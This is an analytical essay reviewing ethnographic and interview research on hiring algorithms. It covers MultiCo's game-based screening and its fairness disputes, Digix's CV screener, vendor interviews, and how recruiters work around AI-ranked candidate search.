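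This is good advice for a researcher looking for someone to interview, but it would do little to reassure an applicant, because a data scientist who reviews the model every quarter is not reviewing individual applications. "Human in the loop" usually has a narrower meaning, which requires a person who can check or change a recommendation.

Seaver also criticizes audits that compare a tool's inputs with its outputs. He thinks they reinforce the idea that nobody can know what happens inside, though he doesn't blame auditors for the secrecy. The criticism has some merit for tests that don't look inside the software, but it doesn't apply to the 2021 audit of pymetrics, whose auditors read the code.

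### Why watch people when you can ask them?

Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that months of observation are often necessary, even though an interview takes only an hour, because what people say is a poor guide to what they do. They call inferring behavior from statements the "attitudinal fallacy". In their view, people act in response to a situation and the others in it, and an interview takes them out of that situation.

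A classic example of the difference between what people say and what they do dates from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. The three made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and were refused service once. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

People who give inaccurate answers aren't necessarily lying. Jerolmack and Khan describe factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had observed them concluded that they were answering a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves going. Similarly, a recruiter who says she reads every CV may be describing how she intends to work.

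Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said about hiring with what they did. In 2001, pairs of male college students posing as job seekers applied for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and one student in each pair presented a record of a drug conviction. Two white students applied to 150 of the employers and two Black students to the other 200, according to Pager's *The mark of a criminal record*. Several months later, the same employers were asked in a telephone survey how likely they were to hire an applicant with a drug conviction.

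Pager and Quillian published the results in 2005. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* reports that more than 60% of employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire an applicant with a conviction, whether the interviewer described him as white or Black. But employers had called back only 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the Black ones. (Jerolmack and Khan give 14.7% for the Black applicants.) Anyone who relied on the survey would have badly overestimated these men's chances and missed the racial gap.

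Some of the difference may come from the survey question, since an employer can be willing to hire someone with a conviction and still prefer another of the 30 people who applied. It is also less clear whether the employers who sounded more willing were somewhat more likely to call. Jerolmack and Khan say that the survey answers were useless for predicting behaviour, but the percentages imply only about 35 callbacks to applicants with a conviction, too few to detect a modest relationship. A later reanalysis, *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, uses the study to illustrate how to draw inferences from designs with too little statistical power.

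Pager and Quillian's study is also not an ethnography. Nobody watched the employers decide, so the study is stronger evidence against trusting what employers say than for observing them at work. An ethnographer at one of those employers might have waited weeks for an applicant with a conviction, but could then have seen who read the application, what they said about it and whether anyone objected.

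Defenders of interviews reply that researchers want to know about more than conduct. Lamont and Swidler point out that an observer can't see everything that shapes a situation, such as whether someone has a prison record or a family to fall back on. A recruiter may distrust a personality test because she once failed one, and the sociologist will probably learn this only by asking. Interviews also make it easier to compare carefully matched groups, and they can cover events from before the fieldwork began, which an observer may never hear about even after a year on site. An observer's presence also makes the situation artificial.

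*Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) summarises another reply, that talk is a kind of action. This is true in hiring, where a manager can end a candidate's chances by saying she "isn't a fit". But an ethnographer hears that remark in the meeting where it affects the decision, while a manager interviewed a month later may not remember making it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews help to reconstruct events a researcher couldn't observe, and they don't consider ethnography the best method for every question. Lamont and Swidler accept that ethnography is better for studying how people interact in natural settings. Jerolmack and Khan have the stronger case when the question is what recruiters do with a score.

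Before hiring algorithms were common, Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed a hiring committee at work. The people making hiring decisions looked for candidates who resembled them in their hobbies, experiences and manner, and this similarity often outweighed concerns about productivity. Her findings suggest that a recruiter who overrules an algorithm does not necessarily make hiring fairer. A researcher who sees a recruiter overrule one should try to learn what the recruiter is relying on instead.

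### Reasons for doubt

People may behave differently when a sociologist is sitting beside them, and they may also try to use her for their own purposes. One of the YouTube creators in Christin's study revealed at the end of an interview that they had been recording it, and asked to post the recording. The researchers later realised that the creator was trying to draw attention away from a racism scandal.

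Recruiters probably can't disguise their habits from a sociologist for months, especially with vacancies overdue, but they may find it easier to hide rare and embarrassing events. To check whether her presence changed their behavior, she can compare computer logs from before and after she arrived. Recruiters also have more reason to hide a breach of the rules than to stage one, so she should believe it if she sees someone reject 200 applicants unread, but be more cautious about concluding that it doesn't happen if she never sees it.

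Companies also choose which researchers get in. An employer that is proud of its tool is more likely to agree to a study, and may steer the researcher towards its best-run office. If she stays long enough she will hear about the other offices, but she still won't learn about the employers that refused. Scavenging can help with those, since former employees and rejected applicants don't need the company's permission to talk. Christin also mentions Mitchell Duneier's "ethnographic trial", in which the researcher imagines how the people who refused to talk to her would react to the finished study. This is a good habit, but it doesn't produce evidence. At a minimum, she should report how many companies turned her down and what reasons they gave. Formal audits that depend on a vendor's cooperation have the same selection problem.

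A reader who doubts an account of MultiCo can't contact the company to check it. Steven Lubet, a law professor, criticised common practices in ethnography in a 2017 book and suggested how to make them more rigorous. In *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (Social Science Space, 2021), he discusses a response by Alexandra Murphy, Colin Jerolmack and DeAnna Smith, whose review article on data transparency devotes most of a section to his book.

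Researchers in this field have good reason to promise anonymity. A recruiter who admits to bypassing the company's software could lose her job, and without a promise of confidentiality the researcher would probably hear only the official procedure. But if the tool is unnamed, nobody can match the account with a formal audit of it. Researchers could sometimes name the vendor and version while hiding the employer and its staff, though a small vendor's customers may be easy to guess. They could also let an independent colleague inspect the notes in confidence. Some go further and publish their material. A collection on ethnography that Jerolmack and Murphy (2024) introduced includes Diana Enriquez's account of publishing interview data. Field notes are harder to share safely than interviews, because the details that explain an event often identify the office.

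Even a careful study may be out of date when it appears, since fieldwork, analysis and publication can take several years and some tools change every month. Findings about how managers reward recruiters should last longer than findings about a particular screen or error rate. A researcher who stays through several updates can learn which habits survive them, but she shouldn't assume that those habits are permanent. Lamont and Swidler recall that many anthropologists once treated what they saw in a year or two of fieldwork as age-old custom, until Renato Rosaldo showed that the Ilongot headhunters of the Philippines had a history of constant change. An ethnography from 2018 may be a good guide to how recruiters dispute a score, but it can't show how they treat software that contacts and interviews candidates by itself.

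### What one case can establish

The most common objection is that the company studied may be unusual. It may well be, and spending more time there doesn't help much. A sociologist who records 500 decisions by four recruiters learns a lot about those recruiters, but she still has a sample of one company. If three of the four ignore low scores, she can't conclude that 75% of employers do.

A single case can disprove a claim that something always happens, such as a vendor's claim that recruiters review every recommendation before rejecting anyone. A case can also show how something happens, in enough detail for others to look for it elsewhere. Our sociologist might conclude that recruiters lower the cutoff for urgent jobs when managers judge them on speed and nobody checks the setting. This claim covers any office that meets those conditions, and her two offices can't fully test it. As Lamont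 and Swidler point out, most ethnographers can't vary a situation to learn which parts of it matter. The next researcher should look for an employer whose managers also reward speed but approve every change to the cutoff. If recruiters there lower it just as often, the explanation is probably wrong.

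## What happens inside a company that builds or adopts a hiring algorithm?

The best-documented company in this field is MultiCo, the pseudonymous multinational mentioned earlier. It sells consumer goods, employs almost 200,000 people and has annual revenues of more than $50 billion. Every year over 10,000 people apply for about 100 places on its graduate trainee programmes in Europe. In 2018 the company began screening applicants with software from a vendor that the researchers call NeuroYou.

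*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes what followed. Between October 2018 and April 2019, the researchers spent 726 hours, roughly three days a week, observing the people who worked with the software. They attended 110 meetings and 27 selection events, where managers assess candidates in person. They conducted 32 formal and 18 informal interviews with candidates, HR staff, NeuroYou employees and MultiCo's "AI team", which consisted of several data scientists and a People Analytics manager. The list of interviewees doesn't include the managers who assessed candidates, so the paper's account of those managers apparently relies on observation.

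The paper's main argument is that people at MultiCo agreed about fairness before the software arrived and came into conflict over it afterwards. The evidence for the conflict is much better than the evidence for the earlier agreement, because the researchers began observing only after the software went live. By the paper's own dates, some of the quotations that illustrate the earlier agreement come from field notes taken after the launch.

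### The pilot

MultiCo's HR staff already saw themselves as the guardians of fair hiring. They took CVs away from managers at selection events, trained managers to notice unconscious bias, and challenged those who rejected someone for lacking "culture fit". Managers joked about the "bias police" but mostly cooperated. One admitted to his colleagues that he had written off an old-fashioned British candidate as soon as the man walked in, and invited them to disagree.

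In spring 2017 the HR team began to consider technology, partly because the company wanted to digitise HR in general. That summer the HR director brought in the People Analytics manager for the project, and in the autumn the team tried out NeuroYou's product. More than 350 current trainee candidates played its games and recorded answers to video questions, as did 40 employees whom the company chose for their top performance appraisals. According to NeuroYou, the software assessed over 150 skills and traits, such as assertiveness and the ability to switch between tasks.

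The pilot showed that assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, but the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased, and they repeated the finding at every final panel.

The evidence was weaker than they made it sound. Forty people is a small group, and comparing two groups on 150 traits will probably produce seven or eight differences that look statistically significant by luck alone. The paper doesn't report how large the gap in extraversion was. The 40 also owed their status to appraisals, which normally come from managers, the same kind of people whose judgement HR distrusted. Still, the HR team may have been right, since confident talkers plausibly do well at selection events whatever they are like at work.

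The AI team then built the hiring algorithm from the pilot data. The algorithm compared an applicant's traits with those of the top performers and expressed the overlap as a percentage match score. People at MultiCo read a high score as a prediction of success, although a 95% match does not mean a 95% chance of doing well in the job.

Applicants now went through four steps. They played the games, recorded a video interview, spent a day at the company doing role plays and a structured interview with junior managers, and met a panel of senior managers, who decided whom to hire. HR wanted a person involved at every step. The team didn't yet consider the software's video scores reliable, so it ignored them and marked the videos by hand on a standard form.

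People were less involved in assessing the games. The HR team reviewed the scores at its weekly meeting and rejected candidates who fell below a fixed cutoff, which the AI team had calculated from the pilot. The software did not reject anyone automatically, but a recruiter could keep a candidate who scored below the cutoff only by breaking the team's own rule.

### The cutoff starts to move

Recruiters soon broke the rule of a single cutoff score, because it took no account of how many people wanted each job, and managers on less popular programmes had hiring targets to meet. For the management programme in Germany, where MultiCo had a strong reputation, recruiters could insist on a score of at least 85. They knew they couldn't be as selective for the supply programme in the UK.

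They also made exceptions for individuals, sometimes because the job required a certain language or degree and sometimes because a recruiter wanted to give someone a chance. One recruiter said of a candidate just below the cutoff, "If it's one percent difference, you can just move her forward."

These exceptions worried the HR manager, who had told a new colleague that the process had to assess everyone the same way. She asked the AI team for cutoffs that would differ between programmes but stay the same for a whole recruitment cycle. This was a sensible compromise, because people who applied to the same programme in October and March would at least face the same cutoff. Fixed cutoffs alone would not stop recruiters from granting favours to individuals.

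Several months after the launch, the AI team discovered a bigger irregularity. One group of candidates had reached the next step without going through the algorithm's filter. The recruiters had started using the algorithm at different times, and one of them had used the wrong algorithm for another week. This dismayed the People Analytics manager, who had wanted to compare candidates from before and after the software was introduced. She considered the data contaminated and the assessment unfair.

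The HR team drew a different lesson from the case of a man the paper calls Alex. He had received an offer from the sales programme in Spain, with a game score of 83, although the algorithm had never assessed him for selection. MultiCo would have rejected him under the rules then in force. An HR professional concluded that a candidate's success was unpredictable.

One person's case is weak evidence for that conclusion. Alex's offer shows that the assessors liked him, but he declined it, so nobody found out how well he would have done the job. Still, the accident could have been more useful than either team seems to have realised. It was a rough version of the experiment that Sarah Bana recommends, letting some applicants through whatever their score, although MultiCo hadn't picked them at random. The company could have followed the whole group through the later steps to check whether the low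 scorers did any worse with the assessors.

### When the software and the people disagreed

A sales manager wanted to hire an intern who had scored 30 on the hiring test, which was a game. "So basically I cannot concentrate," the intern told the researchers, adding that this was "kind of true". He said he had been lucky that the internship itself didn't require the test. The manager was furious because he had watched the intern succeed at the work and thought a human assessment should count for more than a game.

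The HR team replied that it had to treat everyone consistently. The manager surely had the better evidence about whether this intern could do the job. But he also had a stake in the answer, and if managers could rescue their own interns, applicants who had not interned at MultiCo would face a harder test than those who had.

Other managers disliked the idea of a standard profile altogether. They argued that hiring people with the same traits would make the company less diverse, and one spoke of "cloning people". Some responded by looking for qualities that the software didn't measure. One manager reported always checking whether candidates took the lead but also let others speak.

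Some candidates also complained that they didn't recognise themselves in the report they received after the games, or that playing a game had given them no opportunity to show what they could do. One demanded that the company delete his data, which it did. HR staff told applicants that the games were impossible to fake, but some candidates looked for ways to improve their scores. A rejected applicant opened a second account with a new email address and scored highly, but the recruiters noticed and turned him down again. Another candidate explained that two people with a phone could beat a memory game by photographing the figures.

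The argument peaked in spring 2019, when the People Analytics manager proudly presented her latest results to the HR team. They showed that assessors had turned down candidates with match scores as high as 92. The HR manager asked whether the software worked, and her colleague asked whether the human assessment did. The HR manager answered that one of the two must be failing, because their results didn't match.

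Neither the software nor the assessors had to be failing. MultiCo had about 100 places for more than 10,000 applicants, so if 1,000 of them scored above 90, at least 900 of those high scorers would not be hired. The cutoff can also make a useful score look useless, because most of the people who reached the assessors had already scored well and the remaining differences between their scores were small. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which player on a professional basketball team scores the most points.

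To find out who was right, MultiCo needed to know how its new trainees performed at work, including some with low scores. It is very unlikely to have had that information by spring 2019.

### What each group meant by fairness

Van den Broek and colleagues interpret these quarrels using Leventhal's 1980 list of conditions for fairness. According to Leventhal, people consider a procedure fair if it is consistent, suppresses personal bias, uses accurate information, allows mistakes to be corrected, represents the interests of those affected and respects ethical values. Nobody at MultiCo would have objected to any of these conditions, but quarrels arose when different conditions supported different decisions about the same person.

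Suppose a woman scores 84 for a programme with a cutoff of 85. The HR manager would reject her for consistency, because the team has already rejected other people with 84. A recruiter might want to correct the software because one point probably means nothing, or might ask how badly the programme needs applicants. The paper calls considering that need representativeness, since it takes account of what managers in different places need. If the woman had worked for the sales manager, he would say that accuracy required asking him about her. The People Analytics manager would object to an exception partly because it would spoil her data. The candidate might say that she deserved a chance to show what she could do, and that a test of remembering shapes didn't give her one.

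Most of these positions are recognisable as ideas about fairness. Representativeness is the least convincing, at least as an explanation for the lower cutoff in Britain. The recruiters had places to fill and too few applicants, which sounds more like supply and demand than a competing idea of fairness. The exceptions recruiters made for individuals fit the label of correctability better.

HR's idea of fairness also changed. HR first set out to suppress managers' bias, then adopted accuracy and consistency as goals when NeuroYou promised them, and added correctability when it decided to keep people involved. An applicant's score could therefore mean different things as it passed from the AI team to the recruiters to the managers. Christin's method of refraction is meant to detect this kind of change.

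Researchers who design recommendation software have started to account for differences in what stakeholders need. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) treats matching CVs to vacancies as a problem with several stakeholders. A designer could weight each stakeholder's needs in the software, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

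The 2019 paper ends with the dispute at MultiCo unresolved. *Is There Fairness in AI?* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2025), a later work on a large international company, describes how HR's version of fairness crowded out the ways other experts had tried to be fair. HR's official responsibility for fairness gave authority to the AI procedures, and the procedures in turn strengthened HR's claim to that responsibility.

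Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024), in *Hiring algorithms*, explain that HR professionals who embraced an AI hiring tool could gain influence over managers who valued its results. But the professionals spent more and more of their time doing work the algorithm required, and had fewer opportunities to develop and use their own expertise.

### What an audit or the company's logs would have shown

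An auditor who tested only MultiCo's software would have missed nearly all of this. The company's records could have shown much of it, if someone had kept and checked them.

| What happened | Audit of the software | Company logs | What took fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters changed the cutoff | Results at any cutoff, but not the one in use | Each cutoff and its date | The pressure of hiring targets, and the HR manager's unease |
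| One group skipped the filter | Nothing | Candidates who advanced without a decision based on their score | The two teams' opposite conclusions |
| The intern scored 30 | The score | The score and the rejection, plus the internship if someone linked the files | The sales manager's case against the result |
| Assessors turned down high scorers | Nothing | Scores beside final decisions | How each team blamed the other's method |
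| An applicant opened a second account | Whether scores change on a second attempt | Two accounts with matching details | Why the recruiters rejected the better score |
| Managers looked for unmeasured qualities | Nothing | Perhaps a comment on a scoring form | The managers' fear of "cloning" |

MultiCo's AI team found the group that skipped the filter, and the high scorers who were rejected, without an ethnographer's help. The researchers mostly added an explanation of why people acted as they did and how they interpreted the results. This explanation is useful because someone who saw only the changing cutoffs in a log might conclude that the recruiters needed more training, when they already understood the rule and had vacancies to fill.

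An audit would also have shown whether women passed the games as often as men. HR adopted the software partly to make the company more diverse, and the groups at MultiCo argued at length about whether the procedure was fair, but the 2019 paper gives no selection rates by gender, nationality or ethnicity.

### Why the developers brought the experts back

*When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a 2021 article by the same three researchers, reports a two-year ethnography of developers building a machine-learning hiring system for a large international organisation. Elmira van den Broek's profile page at the Stockholm School of Economics has a summary.

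The developers at first wanted to get domain experts, in this case people who knew about hiring, "out the loop", because machine learning is supposed to find patterns in data that experts have missed. Building recruiters' idea of a good candidate into the software may only automate the opinions the developers hoped to improve on, but ignoring recruiters completely may produce software that has little to do with hiring.

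The developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge. Working closely with the technology made both developers and experts think about how they reached their conclusions, a process the researchers call mutual learning. They eventually settled on a hybrid practice that combined machine learning with the experts' judgement.

The MultiCo case helps show why it is so difficult to leave experts out. The algorithm needed examples of success, and MultiCo took these from its performance appraisals, so the model included human opinion from the beginning. The AI team could calculate a cutoff from the pilot data, but the recruiters knew which programmes struggled to attract applicants. Some senior managers also learned from the algorithm. After hearing about the extraversion result, they began to question their own preferences and wanted to play the games themselves.

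The two papers almost certainly describe the same company. They have the same authors, and both describe a hiring system at a large international organisation. Van den Broek's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), draws on a single three-year ethnography of one vendor and its main client, which fits NeuroYou and MultiCo. Umeå University's announcement of a talk, *AI and fairness* (2023), also refers to three years in the HR department of one large international company. This is an inference from the descriptions and dates, but it would be odd if the researchers had studied two such companies and written a thesis about only one.

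The periods of seven months, two years and three years in these publications are therefore probably overlapping parts of one project. The 2024 and 2025 articles very likely belong to it too. Counting each publication as separate support for a finding would mean counting the same company several times.

A teaching video from VU Amsterdam, where van den Broek took her doctorate, describes a hiring project in which a complex matching algorithm failed because it didn't fit the way recruiters already worked. A simpler tool succeeded by pointing out candidates the recruiters had overlooked. The university doesn't name the company, so this may or may not be the same project. The simpler tool was less ambitious, since it left the recruiters' judgement in place and helped with one of its weaknesses.

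### Recruiters as the standard of accuracy

*Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) compares two HR algorithms that a French telecommunications company developed at the same time in 2016 and 2017. The company, given the pseudonym Digix, had about 90,000 employees. One algorithm screened the CVs of outside applicants, and the other recommended training courses to staff. The developers took experts' judgement as their standard.

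One author had unusual access because she worked at Digix as a project manager and led the work on the training recommender. She studied her colleagues covertly, collecting more than 230 documents and interviewing one data scientist from each project. The paper defends the secrecy by arguing that the material was part of her job and that the research had no effect on the company, but her colleagues had no chance to refuse. The secrecy did keep them from changing their behavior for a researcher, which is a common problem in such studies.

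The evidence on the CV screener is also thinner, because somebody else managed that tool. The account depends heavily on a 90-minute interview with its data scientist and a smaller set of documents.

Digix received more than 100,000 CVs a year for 6,000 to 10,000 advertised jobs, and its data scientists estimated that two thirds of the applications didn't meet the criteria. Their screener compared the words in a CV with those in the job advertisement, taking account of where the words appeared, and produced a percentage match. The developers then went through CVs with recruiters and adjusted the software so that its results were closer to the recruiters' choices.

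To test the software, the data scientist compared its top 20 CVs for an advertisement with the recruiters' top 20, and reported 84% agreement. In every ten CVs, the recruiters kept one or two that the software discarded. The data scientist called this "socially acceptable" but couldn't really explain the differences, because the recruiters relied so much on intuition.

The 84% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many people applied. If there were 100 applicants, two lists of 20 names drawn at random would share about four names, so 84% would be impressive. If there were 25, the random lists would share about 16 names, or 80%. Digix received only about 10 to 17 CVs per job on average, and the paper doesn't say how many people applied to the advertisements in the test.

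Even in a large pool, the test would measure how well the software imitated recruiters, not whether either chose good employees. The data scientist on the other project thought a recommendation was useful if it turned up something people wouldn't have found for themselves, and saw no point in recommending a sixth Beatles record to someone who had bought five. On that view, some of the CVs that the screener and the recruiters disagreed about were the most interesting ones, but nobody knows what became of those applicants.

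### Should the developers have used gender?

Digix's data scientists and lawyers also disagreed about fairness, but their dispute was about the data rather than the score. The data scientists wanted as much good data as possible, including gender, because they thought it could help them find and correct existing bias. The lawyers wanted the company to list and justify its data before building began, and to leave gender out because the law prohibits discrimination on that basis. HR staff, who worried about lawsuits, relied on the lawyers' advice. Together they excluded gender and kept the data to a minimum.

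The lawyers' rule prevents a model from using gender directly, but not from using information that indicates it, such as a women's football team on a CV. And without a record of applicants' gender, the company can't calculate an impact ratio to see whether the screener rejects women more often. The data scientists had the stronger argument, but they could have acted on it without putting gender into the model. For example, pymetrics used gender only to test its models' results. French data protection rules might have made this harder for Digix, but the two sides' main concerns were more compatible than they appeared.

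HR also demanded that ordinary people be able to understand the software. This was one reason the developers compared words instead of trying something more sophisticated. Coron and Porcher point out that HR was willing to give up some performance for a clear explanation.

But the explanations went only to people inside the company. About 1,700 of the 10,000 employees whom Digix invited to the training project volunteered for it. When some of them complained on the internal social network about irrelevant suggestions, the team sent all participants a document explaining how the recommender worked. Recruiters received an explanation of the CV screener, but the applicants whose CVs it processed weren't told about it. According to its data scientist, the only issue with applicants was making sure that Digix could show it hadn't discriminated if one of them appealed.

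Coron and Porcher note that HR managers are psychologically closer to the people who use an algorithm than data scientists or lawyers are, and that this distance can affect judgements about fairness. Applicants were outsiders to all three groups, which may have made them easy to overlook. Power probably mattered too. The training project needed volunteers, who could complain where their colleagues would see it, whereas an applicant who doesn't know about the software can't object to it. The two projects took place in the same company, in the same years, with the same kinds of professionals, so a general indifference to transparency at Digix can't explain why employees got an explanation and applicants didn't.

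When anyone questioned the quality of the results, the data scientists replied that the algorithms only made recommendations and that the people who used them were responsible. That answer is reasonable when an algorithm recommends a training course, which an employee can ignore, but less reasonable when a screening algorithm puts a CV at the bottom of the list, because a recruiter may never open it.

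### What vendors sell and employers want

MultiCo's HR team said it wanted fairer hiring, and it spent a long time arguing about what that meant. Other employers may have simpler motives. Sartori and Collett (2025), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality*, interviewed 17 people at 12 companies in Italy, seven that sold AI recruitment tools and five that bought them. They asked one client how the company made sure its system didn't perpetuate inequality, and the client replied, "We have actually not honestly asked ourselves this question." The client had bought the tool for speed, because it hired many salespeople.

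Sartori, of the University of Bologna, and Collett, of the Oxford Internet Institute, organise their findings around three images from their interviews. One vendor described the software as a "third eye" that sees candidates without human prejudice. A client compared technology to a river that nobody can stop. Another vendor complained that buyers look at the car and know nothing about what is under the bonnet.

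The idea of the third eye rested mainly on removing names, ages and photographs from CVs, and on measuring soft skills such as confidence instead of formal qualifications. One client insisted that "the machine cannot discriminate because it has not been told to discriminate." This is wrong, because software can have a disparate impact without being designed to discriminate. A vendor unintentionally gave an example, saying that 95% of the data scientists selected for jobs were men because 95% of data science graduates were men, and offering this as proof of equal treatment. The software may well treat every graduate alike, but it passes on an imbalance that arose at university or earlier. Measuring soft skills doesn't avoid the problem either, because upbringing and education influence how confident people are and how they speak.

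Companies could avoid answering for the consequences of hiring algorithms by saying that competition forced everyone to adopt them. Several vendors knew surprisingly little about their own products. The chief executive of a company that sold video analysis couldn't say what type of machine learning it used, and referred the question to his data scientists. Another vendor claimed that an accent or a stutter made no difference because the company analysed only the transcript of an interview, but admitted under further questioning that it also analysed emotion from the audio.

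That admission shows how much a persistent interviewer can find out in less than an hour. But the interviews lasted only 30 to 60 minutes, took place online and were mostly with people in charge, who may know less than their staff about how a tool works or how recruiters use it. A quarter of the 48 Italian companies that Sartori and Collett approached agreed to take part, and none of the 20 American and British vendors they contacted replied.

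The authors conclude that these priorities are leading to a future in which hiring continues to perpetuate inequality, but they acknowledge that they had no data on the tools' effects. Software bought to save time could happen to make hiring fairer, and even a company like MultiCo, which bought it for fairness, could end up with less fair hiring. The interviews do show that some buyers weren't asking about inequality, which gives their vendors little commercial reason to look into it.

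Concern about fairness can also turn into concern about being sued. King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) describes research on how 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about these tools. In that research, HR leaders and AI companies could appear cautious while treating fairness as a legal and reputational risk to manage. Digix's lawyers fit that description. Excluding gender reduced one legal risk but made it harder for the company to find out whether its screener was fair.

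It is harder to tell who is responsible when several companies contribute to one product. *Inequity in Algorithmic Matching in HR* (Fonsagrive, 2025), an ethnography of the recruitment software industry, describes how one company supplies a matching algorithm and another distributes it as part of its own software. The suppliers' algorithms broke the rules of procedural justice, the same kind of rules the groups at MultiCo were arguing about. The distributors concentrated on productivity and recognised neither the problem nor their own part in spreading it. The Italian chief executive who couldn't say what kind of machine learning his company used had mentioned that part of the technology came from outside.

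## How do recruiters use the tools and work around them?

Recruiters rarely build hiring algorithms and often have no say in buying them, but they have to use them to fill jobs. To source candidates, they often search a database such as LinkedIn's.

### What a search string tells a recruiter

Recruiters traditionally search with a Boolean string, which joins keywords with the words AND, OR and NOT. A recruiter looking for a data scientist might type:

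("data scientist" OR statistician) AND Python AND "New York City" NOT intern

OR widens the search to profiles with either job title. AND narrows it to those that also mention Python and New York City, and NOT removes any profile containing the word "intern".

The string is crude. It misses a statistician who calls herself a quantitative analyst and excludes a senior data scientist who mentions having supervised an intern. But the recruiter can work out why she got her results. If 12 people match and deleting "New York City" raises the number to 240, she knows that location was the obstacle and can ask the hiring manager whether the job could be done remotely.

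The sociologist Mona Sloane argues in *Boolean Clashes* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that AI-driven search breaks this link between keywords and results. The software ranks people by how relevant they probably are, and uses information the recruiter can't see, such as her earlier searches. In Sloane's example, a recruiter needs someone in New York City for tax reasons, but the people at the top of the list live in Hoboken, New Jersey. A few hours later, the same search may bring up people in the Hudson Valley. Because the same search can return different results, the recruiter can't learn much by adjusting a keyword.

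Sloane considers this most important in low-volume recruiting, where suitable people are scarce and recruiters take pride in a well-made search string. Her account is perhaps a little generous to the old method. Software that recognises a quantitative analyst as a kind of statistician is useful, and for many jobs someone in Hoboken would be fine. But the recruiter has a firm requirement and cannot mark it as firm in the software. A strict location filter would solve this problem in products that still have one.

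### Taking back control of the search

Some recruiters try to neutralise the ranking, or even to confuse it. According to Sloane's column, they know that the system records their behaviour and uses it to shape later results, so they run a wide range of search strings, save all the results in a spreadsheet and go through them by hand. This is a workaround, a way of getting the job done that departs from a tool's prescribed use. It is slow because the recruiters do the sorting that the software was supposed to do for them.

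The column doesn't include the number of recruiters Sloane studied or how many of them kept spreadsheets. On a 2022 RecruitingDaily podcast, she described ongoing interviews and invited listeners to take part. When she asked recruiters whether they wondered how a ranking came about, some said they were too busy filling jobs, while others had experimented with the tool to see what changed. Recruiters who are too busy to wonder about a ranking seem unlikely to build a spreadsheet to work around it, so the elaborate workarounds may be limited to a determined minority, but someone would have to watch recruiters search to find out.

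Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 26 people between June and September 2020 for an earlier study, *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021). They analysed the interviews with the 15 people who had the most experience of AI hiring software. Eight of them talked mainly about sourcing and seven about assessing applicants.

One technical recruiter used LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter every day, but in ways she said "skirt the AI functionality". She wrote her own Boolean searches and often changed the order of the results. She also avoided voting candidates up or down, because she shared her employer's account and worried that her votes would affect what her colleagues saw. A drawback of her method was that a loose search for Python put someone at the top who had used the language but never specialised in it, so she had to read further down the list. She also complained that websites were removing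 the manual controls she relied on.

A recruiter with 22 years' experience paid for a search tool himself when his company refused to, and "liked" candidates to teach it his preferences. After he had liked several people from Google, it showed him only people from Google, but he still expected the software to improve.

Li and colleagues give more weight to the job being filled than to experience in explaining why recruiters differ over these tools. A recruiter with six months' experience was delighted by how easy the searching was, and a director with six years' experience thought the tool he had tried wasn't worth the money, but the man who paid out of his own pocket was the most experienced of the eight. The recruiter who avoided the AI features worked outside the main technology centres and had done well by hiring people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements. A tool that looked for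 close matches would have hidden them. The explanation is sensible, but tentative because it is based on only eight people.

Sloane has also worked on making the rankings easier to understand. Sloane, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems*, propose a label for ranking tools such as LinkedIn Recruiter, like the nutrition label on food. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, apply profession-specific transparency to HR tools, with a database. The recruiter could learn from a label that the software treats "New York City" as a preference, which would explain why it shows her people in Hoboken, but the label wouldn't let her change the setting. Li and colleagues make the more practical suggestion that vendors keep manual search and let recruiters compare its results with the AI's.

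### Guessing gender and race

Recruiters also work around the software to make a candidate pool more diverse. Sloane reports that they may guess someone's gender or race from where the person lives or studied.

*How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring* (Fernandez Cruz, 2024) draws on interviews with 42 American recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. They worked in high-volume settings, which usually means at least 250 applications per job. Eighteen said that managers had directly asked them to find candidates by race or gender. One healthcare recruiter, whose performance targets included diversity, said that most people of colour advertise their race on LinkedIn and that "I just follow the breadcrumbs." This meant searching for phrases such as "Black Business Student Association".

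These searches can reduce bias if the usual ranking, or the recruiter's own network, keeps overlooking the same people. But if a database contains 100 qualified Black candidates and only 15 mention a student association, the search misses the other 85. It favours people who attended a university with such an association and chose to mention it, and misses those who left it off their profiles because they feared discrimination. A guess based on a neighbourhood or a college may also be wrong.

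Recruiters can use the same clues to keep people out. A hiring manager asked a finance recruiter, who was filling jobs in China, Japan and Singapore, to find people who would "feel comfortable there". The recruiter took this as a request for Asian candidates only. Other recruiters estimated candidates' ages from their graduation years when a manager wanted "real-world experience". An audit that fed standard searches into the software would miss this discrimination because it depends on what the recruiter types.

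Neither author reports the make-up of a candidate pool before and after such a search, so it is unclear how often the guessing helped. A researcher could find out by saving both lists and asking the candidates to describe themselves.

### What recruiters judge outside the software

Most of the recruiters in Fernandez Cruz's study used LinkedIn Recruiter, and most began with the job advertisement's requirements, such as a degree or a number of years in the industry. They then judged qualities that the software had no filter for.

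A recruiter for an educational nonprofit rated candidates' leadership from 1 to 5. Student body presidents were at the top of the scale, while an after-school tutor got a 2 because tutors usually influence one person at a time. He admitted that the rating was a best guess from the person's LinkedIn profile, but he then uploaded it to the candidate's file. A manager who opened the file later might well take the number for a measurement.

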